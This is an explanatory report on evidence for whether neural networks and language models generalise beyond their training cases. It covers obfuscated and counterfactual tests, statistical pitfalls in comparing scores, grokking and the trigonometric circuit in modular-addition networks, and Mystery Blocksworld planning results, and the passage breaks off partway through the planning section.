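# Do neural networks generalise beyond their training cases? The evidence from obfuscated tests

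## What generalising beyond the training cases means, and how an obfuscated test works

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs on those examples are right or nearly right. The network generalises if it also succeeds on cases outside those examples. Recent debate about generalisation has centred on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from an internet-sized body of writing to predict the next piece of text. These models solve many problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but researchers disagree about how. The models may apply methods that work for any problem of the same kind, or they may match each problem to similar ones in the training text. One way to find out is to change a problem that a model already solves and test the model again.

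Here is an old puzzle:

> You have a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap. Measure out exactly 4 litres.

And here it is with new words:

> A plim holds at most 3 zans and a grood at most 5; both start with none. You may raise either to its limit, drop either to none, or shift zans from one to the other until the first has none or the second is at its limit. Bring the grood to exactly 4 zans.

The same six moves solve both versions: filling the larger container, pouring from it into the smaller (which leaves 2), emptying the smaller, pouring the 2 into it, refilling the larger, and topping up the smaller, which takes 1 and leaves 4 in the larger. The jug version and its solution are all over the web, which has no mention of plims. A model that solves only the jug version may have memorised the solution. It may have learned a real method but use it only when the words "jug" and "litre" appear.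 Or it may have failed to follow the new version because it is longer, at 55 words instead of 16, since it has to spell out what everybody knows about jugs.

### The terms

The training distribution is the range of examples a model learned from and how often each kind appeared. For example, it includes many jug puzzles but no plims. Memorisation is storing particular training text well enough to reproduce it. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, which can make memorisation look like skill.

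Language models do memorise, but they are not giant lookup tables. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the debate, cites evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and can store only a limited amount. The more serious sceptical claim, about coverage, is that models' success depends on the training data containing cases close to the test case.

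*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage mathematically. Its simplest task combines three symbols in two steps, $t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$. Suppose the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have always given the same output when followed by the same third symbol. A learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable and work out the answer to (c, d, e) after seeing (a, b, e). An input lies inside coverage if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. The team trained small networks from scratch on a version with 50 symbols. Accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts supporting a swap, so coverage comes in degrees. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on.

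Chang and colleagues drew $f_1$ and $f_2$ at random so that only swapping could help. Outside coverage, no learner could have done better than guess, so failure there isn't evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks. Real problems have more regularity (7 + 5 equals 5 + 7, for example), and they allow for other kinds of generalisation that exploit it.

A general procedure is a method that works for every instance of a problem type, whatever its names, numbers or size. For jug problems, a general procedure, unlike the six moves above, is to keep filling one jug and pouring it into the other, emptying the other whenever it is full. This eventually produces every measurable amount.

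A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). A chain of thought is weaker evidence of a procedure than it looks. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which its logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

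### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is the wrong question

People often ask whether networks only interpolate between their training points or can also extrapolate beyond them. Both words have exact geometric definitions, but these don't help answer the question. Each example can be treated as a point in space, so a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting for a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition and noted that when data vary in many dimensions, a model must extrapolate even if the new cases come from the same source as the training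 cases.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) built their argument on that consequence in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost surely outside if $N$ is smaller. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points. Real pictures show the same pattern. The team used a network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, at least 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the ImageNet photograph collection and zero for CIFAR, a set of small photographs. Networks still classify such test pictures very well. If nearly every new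 input counts as extrapolation, the term doesn't distinguish the inputs a network can handle from those it can't.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that the last internal layer of several picture classifiers could be compressed to 8 numbers, sometimes 4, while preserving their accuracy. In that small space, most test points did lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that a curve described by one number can still wind through many dimensions, and that its hull remains as hard to fill in the larger space. Whether test points lie inside the hull therefore depends on the space in which one measures. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training points tracked accuracy better than membership of the hull did.

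The idea of closeness survives this exchange, but a case can be close to the training data in different respects. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction in regions that the training data support well, under an "appropriate notion of similarity". For text, whether a prediction counts as interpolation depends almost entirely on which notion is used. The plim puzzle has the same structure as the jug puzzle but very different vocabulary. An obfuscated test separates closeness in structure from closeness in vocabulary.

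### Four ways to change a problem

Obfuscation changes the names, symbols and wording of a question but keeps its logical structure and solution. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) applies it to 1,108 reasoning questions. A model that passes the obfuscated test probably uses a method that does not depend on the original words, while one that fails probably does rely on them, provided that nothing else changed along with the words.

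A tester can also keep the wording and vary the values or the size of the problem. If the goal is now to measure 6 litres with a 7-litre and an 11-litre jug, the six stored moves no longer work, but the general procedure still does. A pass rules out recall of the old answer, but it doesn't rule out coverage by the training data, which may contain many jug puzzles with other numbers. A failure is hard to interpret because the shortest solution now takes ten moves, which makes the problem longer as well as less familiar.

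Altered problems, by contrast, keep the familiar surface but change the structure, so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, adding a 4-litre jug to the original puzzle reduces the smallest number of moves to one. A model that answers "six" has matched the puzzle to the famous version and missed the new jug. Difficulty can't excuse this failure, since the altered puzzle is easier than the original, though the model might have taken the extra jug for a mistake in the question. A correct answer shows that the familiar text did not override the stated facts. Counterfactual tasks, which apply an unusual rule to a familiar task, are also altered problems. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used addition in base 9, where 14 + 26 = 41. A model that carries digits by a general procedure should get this right, while one that answers 40 has fallen back on base 10.

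Finally, a tester can invent an entirely new task, as François Chollet did with tests based on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A network cannot pass such a test by recalling a stored answer, although it can still pass by recombining familiar pieces. If it fails, the tester has no score on an original version for comparison and needs another baseline, usually human performance.

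### What a drop in the score proves

The inference from an obfuscated test goes like this:

1. A general procedure gives the same answer whatever the things in the problem are called.
2. The two versions differ only in what things are called.
3. The model scores lower on the renamed version.
4. So, on some of the problems at least, the model was using the names.

The argument depends most on step 2. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own tests, a fall in the score points to overfitting to the usual version only if the two versions are similarly hard. Several things can make one version harder than the other.

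- The new version may be a harder reading task. The reader has to hold fresh definitions in mind, and people suffer from this too: *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) starts from the observation that human programmers use names as signposts, so that misleading ones produce confident mistakes. Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easy question under the same unusual rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. That catches a model that ignored the rule. It does not measure the extra effort of working with it.
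- The new names may make awkward tokens. Models process text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word, and a random name usually breaks into more of them than an ordinary word does.
- The wording may be ambiguous. In the plim puzzle, "the first" means the container that gives, but a reader could take it for the plim.
- The fall may be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with new names and numbers for which earlier researchers had reported a consistent decline. Only 8 of the 20 showed a change larger than chance would readily produce.
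- The difficulty may have changed. Długosz and colleagues also found that the rewritten problems contained larger numbers than the originals. Allowing for that removed half of the cases still standing.

The grading method can also cause a drop in scores. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system behaves, and used a checking program to confirm that each of 111 renamed tasks kept the behaviour of the original. Renaming cut the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 28.3% to 18.2%, a drop that testers would normally attribute to memorisation. Most of it came from the checker, which looked up certain properties by name. In 78 tasks the description left out at least one required name, so the model had to guess it, which is possible for a conventional name like "TypeOK" but not for a renamed one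 like "Octvcq". When the team graded by behaviour instead, on the 90 tasks that allowed it, Claude's drop shrank to 3.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, and the drop for OpenAI's GPT-5 disappeared.

The same team trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on known halves of the tasks. Training on a task made a model more likely to give the correct text, and renaming removed about half of that increase, so memory did play a part. But renaming also lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had not seen in that training, though it may have seen some of them earlier, since nobody outside its developer fully knows what it was trained on. Gemma's score on unseen tasks fell by 1.3 points, which could have been chance. So even when a drop establishes step 4, showing that a model memorised the answer, rather than only used the names, takes separate evidence. Particular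 errors can provide it. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models given familiar programs with new inputs sometimes returned the outputs for the old inputs. A harder reading task would not produce exactly those wrong answers.

A model can also pass for the wrong reason. Renaming leaves the structure intact, and the plim puzzle keeps the numbers 3, 5 and 4, so a model might identify the jug puzzle behind it, recall the six moves and translate them. A tester who sees only the score will mistake this recognition for a general procedure. How much this should count against the model is debatable, because matching plims to jugs correctly takes some grasp of the structure. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their test, which kept the names of well-known algorithms in the descriptions, though scores on tasks with such names fell no more than scores on the others.

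### One hundred pairs of problems

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in both versions and solves 80 of the plain ones and 60 of the obfuscated ones. The drop is 20 percentage points, or 25% of the original score (20 out of 80). Both figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions. A model that solves 8 plain problems and 2 obfuscated ones drops only 6 percentage points but loses 75% of its original score.

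Neither figure tells the tester what happened to individual problems. Two quite different models fit the same totals:

| | Solved both | Plain only | Obfuscated only | Solved neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

With the names changed, Model A failed 20 problems it had solved in the plain version and solved no new ones, as we would expect if it depended on the names. Model B failed half of the problems it had solved in the plain version, but solved 20 that it had failed. Losing helpful names does not explain those gains. More likely, Model B's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Running the plain version twice would show how many results change without any renaming.

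Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from question-by-question differences for this sort of comparison. The usual tool for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching results. With $b$ problems solved only in the plain version and $c$ only in the obfuscated one, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

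$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

Values above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Model A's value is 18.1 and Model B's is 6.0. Both exceed this threshold, but the evidence is much stronger for Model A.

Real results can be much closer. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs from GSM-Symbolic. With chain of thought, the model went from right to wrong on 18 pairs and from wrong to right on 5, with no change on the other 977, so accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. The formula gives 6.3, but this overstates the evidence because the test assumes that pairs are independent. GSM-Symbolic builds its variants from only 100 original questions, so one difficult question can affect many pairs.

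### The main positions

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, argues that language models perform approximate retrieval, meaning that they answer by recombining remembered text instead of working the problem out. His best-known evidence comes from a version of Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, with its words replaced.

Others think that generalisation is limited by what the training data cover. On this view, models can combine what they have seen in new ways and do well wherever the training data give support, but they become unreliable beyond it. Ordinary use seldom reveals this limit because the training data are so large.

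Wu and colleagues think both explanations are true. Under unusual rules, the models they tested mostly scored above chance but well below their usual level. The team interprets this as a sign that the models have some abstract skill but also use narrow procedures tied to the usual conditions.

Długosz and colleagues criticise the tests and consider blanket claims about reasoning premature. They found that the models with a real drop in performance failed in different ways, some at arithmetic and others at keeping track of which quantity belongs to what.

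Millière and Buckner argue that test scores alone cannot show whether a network generalises beyond its training cases. People also reason better about familiar content than about abstract symbols, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. Millière and Buckner would look inside the networks as well. They cite a network trained to trace variables through short programs, which began with shallow shortcuts and ended with a mechanism that worked whatever the variables were.

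## Arithmetic in small networks whose training data is known

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a large commercial model's training data included a given problem. Researchers who train a small network choose its training cases, so they know which cases are new to it. Arithmetic suits these experiments because there are few enough cases to test them all and it is clear what a general procedure would be.

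### Filling in a table

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With 12 hours on the clock, 9 + 7 = 4. With 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 = 37. The full table of sums on the 113-hour clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables of this kind. They used an arbitrary symbol for each number, so nothing indicated that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to learn from the table how the symbols relate. In their best-known run, the operation was division on a 97-hour clock and the network was trained on half of the table. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of that half right. On the other half it showed very little sign of generalising for 100,000 steps, so if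 the run had stopped at 10,000 steps, the network would have seemed only to have memorised its training cases. Its accuracy on the other half then climbed, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. The team called this late improvement grokking.

The networks did not always generalise. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ with the same modulus, networks trained on 95% of the table still hadn't generalised to the rest after 100,000 steps. They had only memorised the results they were trained on, even though the rule is as definite as addition.

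In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from a network's weights what it had learned, which a late jump in accuracy doesn't show. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for a 113-hour clock, about 3,830 sums. The network soon got all of these right. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other 8,940 or so rose to nearly 100%.

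### The method in the weights

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, add the angles and read off the answer. On a clock with $P$ hours, choose a whole number $k$ and let $w = 2\pi k/P$. The number $a$ then becomes the angle $wa$. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

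$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct, because the angle left over is then a whole number of turns.

Take 5 + 4 on a clock with 7 hours, with $k = 1$. Each hour is 51.4°, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The scores are:

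| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On a clock with 113 hours and $k = 1$, the wrong answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to separate them reliably. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours each score about −2.

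The team checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the components for the five values of $k$ reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else cut the network's error by 70%. So the network did solve the sums this way. The method is a general procedure that does not rely on particular training sums. It covers the whole table but nothing beyond it, because the network has no angle for a 114th number.

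Nanda and colleagues also tracked the method as it formed. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric circuit (a group of weights that together do one job) grew steadily, while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy then jumped as the memorised solution disappeared. Weight decay caused this. It is a training rule that pulls all weights towards zero, so that only useful weights stay large. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised.

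The long delay between fitting the training data and generalising depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. The shape of a learning curve doesn't prove that a network has found a rule, so the case for a rule in modular addition rests on the network's weights. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports that models which only store examples can show the course of learning one would expect if abstraction came first.

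### Memorising exceptions while learning the rule

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could memorise completely random labels for ImageNet photographs, as the blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts. Such networks also classify new photographs well when trained on the true labels. Together, these results conflict with older learning theory, which held that a model flexible enough to memorise anything shouldn't be expected to do well on new cases.

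One explanation is benign overfitting. If one entry in twenty of an addition table is a misprint, a network can store the misprints individually and apply the rule everywhere else. It may get new cases very close to a stored misprint wrong, but these errors don't affect the rest. Storing the misprints may even help, because a network that changed its rule to fit them would get ordinary sums wrong. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) uses corrupted arithmetic data like this to distinguish memorisation from generalisation.

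Memorisation can interfere with generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' network had already formed a trigonometric circuit for addition, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until it lost its memorised solution.

Benign overfitting limits what a wrong answer proves in the tests this report covers. The essay applies the idea to altered versions of famous brainteasers, where language models often give the answer to the original. A model that does this may go wrong only on puzzles close to the famous one and reason soundly elsewhere. Its mistake is good evidence that it stored the answer, but weak evidence that it has no general procedure.

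### Cutting a square out of the table

Power, Nanda and their colleagues drew their training entries at random, so nearly every missing entry had neighbours in the training data. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed these neighbours. They further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then held back every sum in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, a square of 441 cases, and trained on the remaining 96%. The training data still included each of these numbers in other sums, such as 50 + 80 and 12 + 50, but never two of them together.

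Wherever the team placed the square of sums left out of training, the model answered correctly near the square's edges and failed towards the middle. Accuracy also dropped inside the missing squares in modular addition, base-9 addition, a simple linear formula and word problems about the legs and heads of chickens and rabbits. A square with sides of 10 caused no drop in ordinary addition, presumably because every case in it was close enough to the edge. Hu and colleagues call the pattern of failures case-based reasoning, meaning that the model relies on similar cases in its training data. By their definition, a model that had learned the rule would do equally well whichever 4% of the sums were missing.

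Next they trained the model to write out its column addition, one digit at a time. Accuracy in the larger squares improved greatly, and the hole shrank to triangles. The model could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. This step can't occur in the units column, which never receives a carry, and the model never saw it in the tens column during training because every sum that required it there was inside the square. The model could add 4 and 4 and had carried a 1 in many other sums, but it couldn't combine the two steps.

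Hu and colleagues' experiment with a 59-hour clock bears most directly on Nanda and colleagues' work. They copied the settings of an earlier grokking experiment in which networks reached 100% accuracy after training on a random 80% of the table. They trained five networks on 92% of the table, leaving out a square in the middle, and the networks again got sums inside the square wrong. An exact trigonometric circuit would have got those sums right, because the network could learn the angle of every number from sums outside the square. Either the circuit did not form, or it formed with errors that affected sums inside the square. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not examine the networks' internal workings, so their experiment doesn't show which happened. It does show that a network's ability to find the rule can depend on which cases it sees, even when it sees more of them.

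Finally, the team tried teaching the rule directly. They put a short program for column addition into each question and trained the model to quote each line before carrying it out. They used two larger pretrained models (models that had already learned from a large body of text), Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and trained them on sums of up to 5 digits. Llama then got about 90% of 9-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when trained only to write out its working. GPT-3.5 scored over 95% on 12-digit sums after training on just 100 examples. The remaining errors were slips, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one, and they became more common as the numbers got longer. So these networks could carry out a general procedure on numbers much longer than those they had trained on, but they had failed to learn it from examples.

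### Facts that a network knows but cannot combine

Knowing the parts of a problem may not be enough to solve it. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. Some conclusions came from two-step composition. For example, "Ada's boss is Ben" and "Ben's home town is Leeds" together imply that the home town of Ada's boss is Leeds. The network had to answer directly, without first writing "Ben".

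The data contained 20 facts about each of 2,000 people and things. The team trained the network on all 40,000 facts but used only 95% of them in the training conclusions. Grokking appeared again on unseen conclusions from that 95%. Accuracy was at most 9.2% when the network had fitted its training data, and it approached 100% after about 50 times as much training. Accuracy on conclusions from the other 5% stayed at zero even after two million steps.

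A second task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. The team set aside 10% of the facts in the same way, and this time the network learned to draw conclusions from them too.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the network stores facts. A transformer processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. In the composition task, the lower layers look up Ada's boss, Ben, and the upper layers then look up Ben's home town. The upper layers can't retrieve facts stored in the lower layers, so the network needs a second copy of the fact about Ben higher up. Training favours forming that copy only if the fact has been the second step in some training conclusion, and the facts set aside never had been. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages side by side and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough, whether or not the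 fact has ever appeared in a conclusion. When the team modified the transformer so that different layers shared weights, composition with the facts set aside improved.

The same analysis shows why the network stopped memorising. In the composition task, memorising would require storing the 40,000 facts and about 274,000 training conclusions. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, and weight decay favours the solution that stores less. As expected, the network generalised sooner when the team increased the number of conclusions per fact, whereas enlarging the whole data set made no difference.

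### How much data coverage takes

Wang and colleagues' network failed at composition even though it had seen every fact it needed. This was a real weakness, caused by the order of its layers. Chang and colleagues saw similar failures outside coverage, where no chain of swaps led back to a training example, but their tasks were random, so any learner would have had to guess there.

Chang and colleagues also worked out how many examples a learner needs if it relies on swaps alone. For two-step problems with $n$ symbols, the number grows roughly as $n^c$, where

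$$c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

and $k$ is the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two pairs of symbols as interchangeable. The exponent therefore lies between 2 and 2.5, and the team measured 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by almost five. For three-step problems the measured exponent was 2.58, which means six times as much data. Networks with 68 million weights and with 1.5 billion had practically the same exponents. A bigger network did not make up for missing examples.

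Learning to write down intermediate results helped the networks. The exponent for three-step problems fell from 2.58 to 1.76, because each step became a small problem of its own.

It helped less where one symbol affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate result. In such problems a swap is valid only between cases that share that symbol, so the evidence splits into many small groups. Networks without written working did not master this task in the usual training time, even when they saw most of the possible combinations. Extremely long training brought accuracy to 96%, but the network still kept a separate representation of the intermediate result for each value of the symbol. Chang and colleagues suggest that planning problems may have this structure, which could partly explain why language models perform poorly on them.

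### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether a network that writes out its steps can combine them in new ways. Their problems use strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate string before the answer.

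The networks got every answer right on combinations of operations that were in their training data. They got 0.01% right on a new combination of familiar operations, and none right when one of the operations was new. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The zeros tell us little. A network that has only ever seen letters replaced can't know what the instruction to move them means, and neither could anyone else. The 0.01% is more serious. Zhao and colleagues scored the working and the answer separately:

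| Training problems | Test problems | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |

For the first test, every training problem that began with a move had continued with a replacement. The network could therefore ignore the second instruction whenever the first was "move", and apparently did. In the second test, the order of the operations makes no difference to the result (APPLE ends up as CCYRN either way), so the network reached the right answer even though it wrote out the steps in the wrong order. Both results support the team's claim that the networks were reproducing familiar chains, and that either the working or the answer can be correct without the other.

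This does not settle whether chain of thought is a mirage in general. Two operations give only four combinations, and training on three of them does little to make a network learn the operations as parts it can combine freely. Adding unseen problems amounting to about 0.015% of the data was generally enough for the networks to generalise quickly, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

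Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If the loss on any one case lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test cases, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on the $n$ training cases, and $\Delta$ the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem guarantees good performance when the distance is small. It doesn't predict failure when the distance is large. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least $B$, which the loss can't exceed anyway. Wang and colleagues' comparison task is a counterexample to any such prediction, since the test conclusions had no overlap with the training data and the network still got them right.

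*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes generalising to new inputs from generalising to new tasks. Chang and colleagues tested new inputs to a fixed task, whereas tests like Zhao and colleagues' combine known operations into new tasks. For new tasks, the paper uses a continuous measure of how well the training tasks cover the operations, instead of classing each task as seen or unseen.

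### Do tiny networks represent large ones?

Studying a network that has one layer, or that was trained only on strings of letters, may reveal little about modern language models. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits, and more complex ones, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Three years later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms.

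Size alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues report it in networks with 62,000 to 14 billion weights, although the largest were existing models that they trained further, so not all of their training data is known. Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 design from scratch on base-9 addition. It got 92% of new sums right when the training sums were chosen at random, but only 30% when the new sums came from a square left out of training.

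Pretraining on a large body of text makes more of a difference. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 sums with a far larger square missing, nearly a fifth of the table. It got 97.5% of the square right, compared with almost 100% when the missing sums were chosen at random. They take the small remaining gap as a sign of case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. This suggestion is hard to test because it sets no limit on how distant a helpful case may be. The model could instead be applying a rule with occasional errors, which would explain the 97.5% at least as well.

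They also fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, and no clear hole appeared in the square. Then they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, and trained the model on the renamed sums. It learned the training sums almost perfectly, but the hole came back. Whatever pretraining had taught the model about addition helped it fill the hole when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in letters.

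## Blocksworld planning with the words replaced

Hu and colleagues' model stopped filling the gap in its addition table once letters replaced the digits. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had already made the same kind of change to planning problems and tested large commercial models on the altered problems. Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgement or on what the actions are called.

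Until late 2024, nearly every language model failed on the renamed problems, and Kambhampati took this as evidence that the models do not plan. Reasoning models have since succeeded on most of the tests that the earlier models failed.

### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld consists of some blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. There are four actions:

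- Pick up: take a clear block from the table.
- Put down: place the held block on the table.
- Stack: place the held block on a clear block.
- Unstack: take a clear block off the block beneath it.

The hand must be empty before it can pick up or unstack.

Suppose block C is on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six steps and builds the tower from the bottom, putting B on C before putting A on B. Clearing A and stacking it on B first achieves half of the goal, but B can't go onto C while A is on top of it.

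Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces its terms with words that normally mean something else. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "on the table" becomes "planet".

| | Plain | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; the hand is empty | C craves A; planet A, planet B; province B, province C; harmony |
| Goal | A is on B; B is on C | A craves B; B craves C |
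| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Step 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Step 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Step 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Step 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Step 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The rules also use the replacement words. To attack an object, province and planet must be true of that object, and harmony must be true. Afterwards all three are false and pain is true of the object, which means that the hand is holding it. Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

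The plain and renamed problems differ in phrasing as well as names. The plain problem describes a hand and some blocks in ordinary sentences. The renamed one lists what must be true before each action and what is true after it, in phrases that are hardly English. A person would find the random strings very hard to follow.

### Why Kambhampati replaced the words

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Kambhampati compared language models to job candidates who are asked why manhole covers are round. The question may once have revealed how a candidate reasons, but now that it is famous, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised it. Language models have been trained on far more questions than any candidate has practised, so a correct plan doesn't show whether the model searched for it or pieced it together from memorised plans. Kambhampati calls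 the second process approximate retrieval.

GPT-4 was then solving about 30% of Blocksworld problems, more than earlier models, and he wanted to know whether planning or retrieval explained the improvement. Changing the names should make remembered text about blocks much less useful, but it makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions and treats every name as an arbitrary symbol. A model's score should therefore collapse if it relies on retrieval, but not if it plans.

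Kambhampati also distinguished knowing about planning from producing a plan that works. A language model can list steps for a wedding that look sensible to someone who never has to carry them out. Planning becomes difficult when one step undoes the conditions another needs, as stacking A on B too early does in the three-block problem. He suspected that many reports of planning ability came from tasks without such conflicts, or from tasks in which a person quietly resolved them.

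Kambhampati did not accept that further training on planning problems would settle the matter. He argued that if a model improved after training on thousands of solved examples, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. This makes the retrieval theory difficult to refute, since almost any success could count as retrieval of something. For instance, a model might have learned from its training text to put every block on the table and then build the required towers. The model would be remembering that method, but the method is also a general procedure that solves every Blocksworld problem. The renaming test makes the theory easier to refute, because it commits Kambhampati to a prediction about scores.

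### The scores up to 2024

The early results matched the prediction. Kambhampati's group tested models on 600 problems from PlanBench, its collection of planning tests. Each problem had 3 to 5 blocks and a shortest plan of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 206 of the problems when they were written in plain English, 26 with the misleading words and 12 with random strings.

Larger and newer models did better on the plain problems but hardly any better on the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared ten ordinary language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on plain Blocksworld, at 62.6%, but scored at most 3.5% on the renamed version. None of the ten models reached 5% on the renamed version.

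To test whether the new vocabulary was simply too hard to read, the group gave GPT-4 a translation of the renamed terms back into block terms. GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain problems and was good at translating, so it should have recovered most of its score, but it reached only 10%. This is good evidence that the unfamiliar words were not the only problem. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacks planning ability, because the group's usual prompt ended with the heading of the plan and left little room to work through the problem first. GPT-4 may have had to translate and plan at once.

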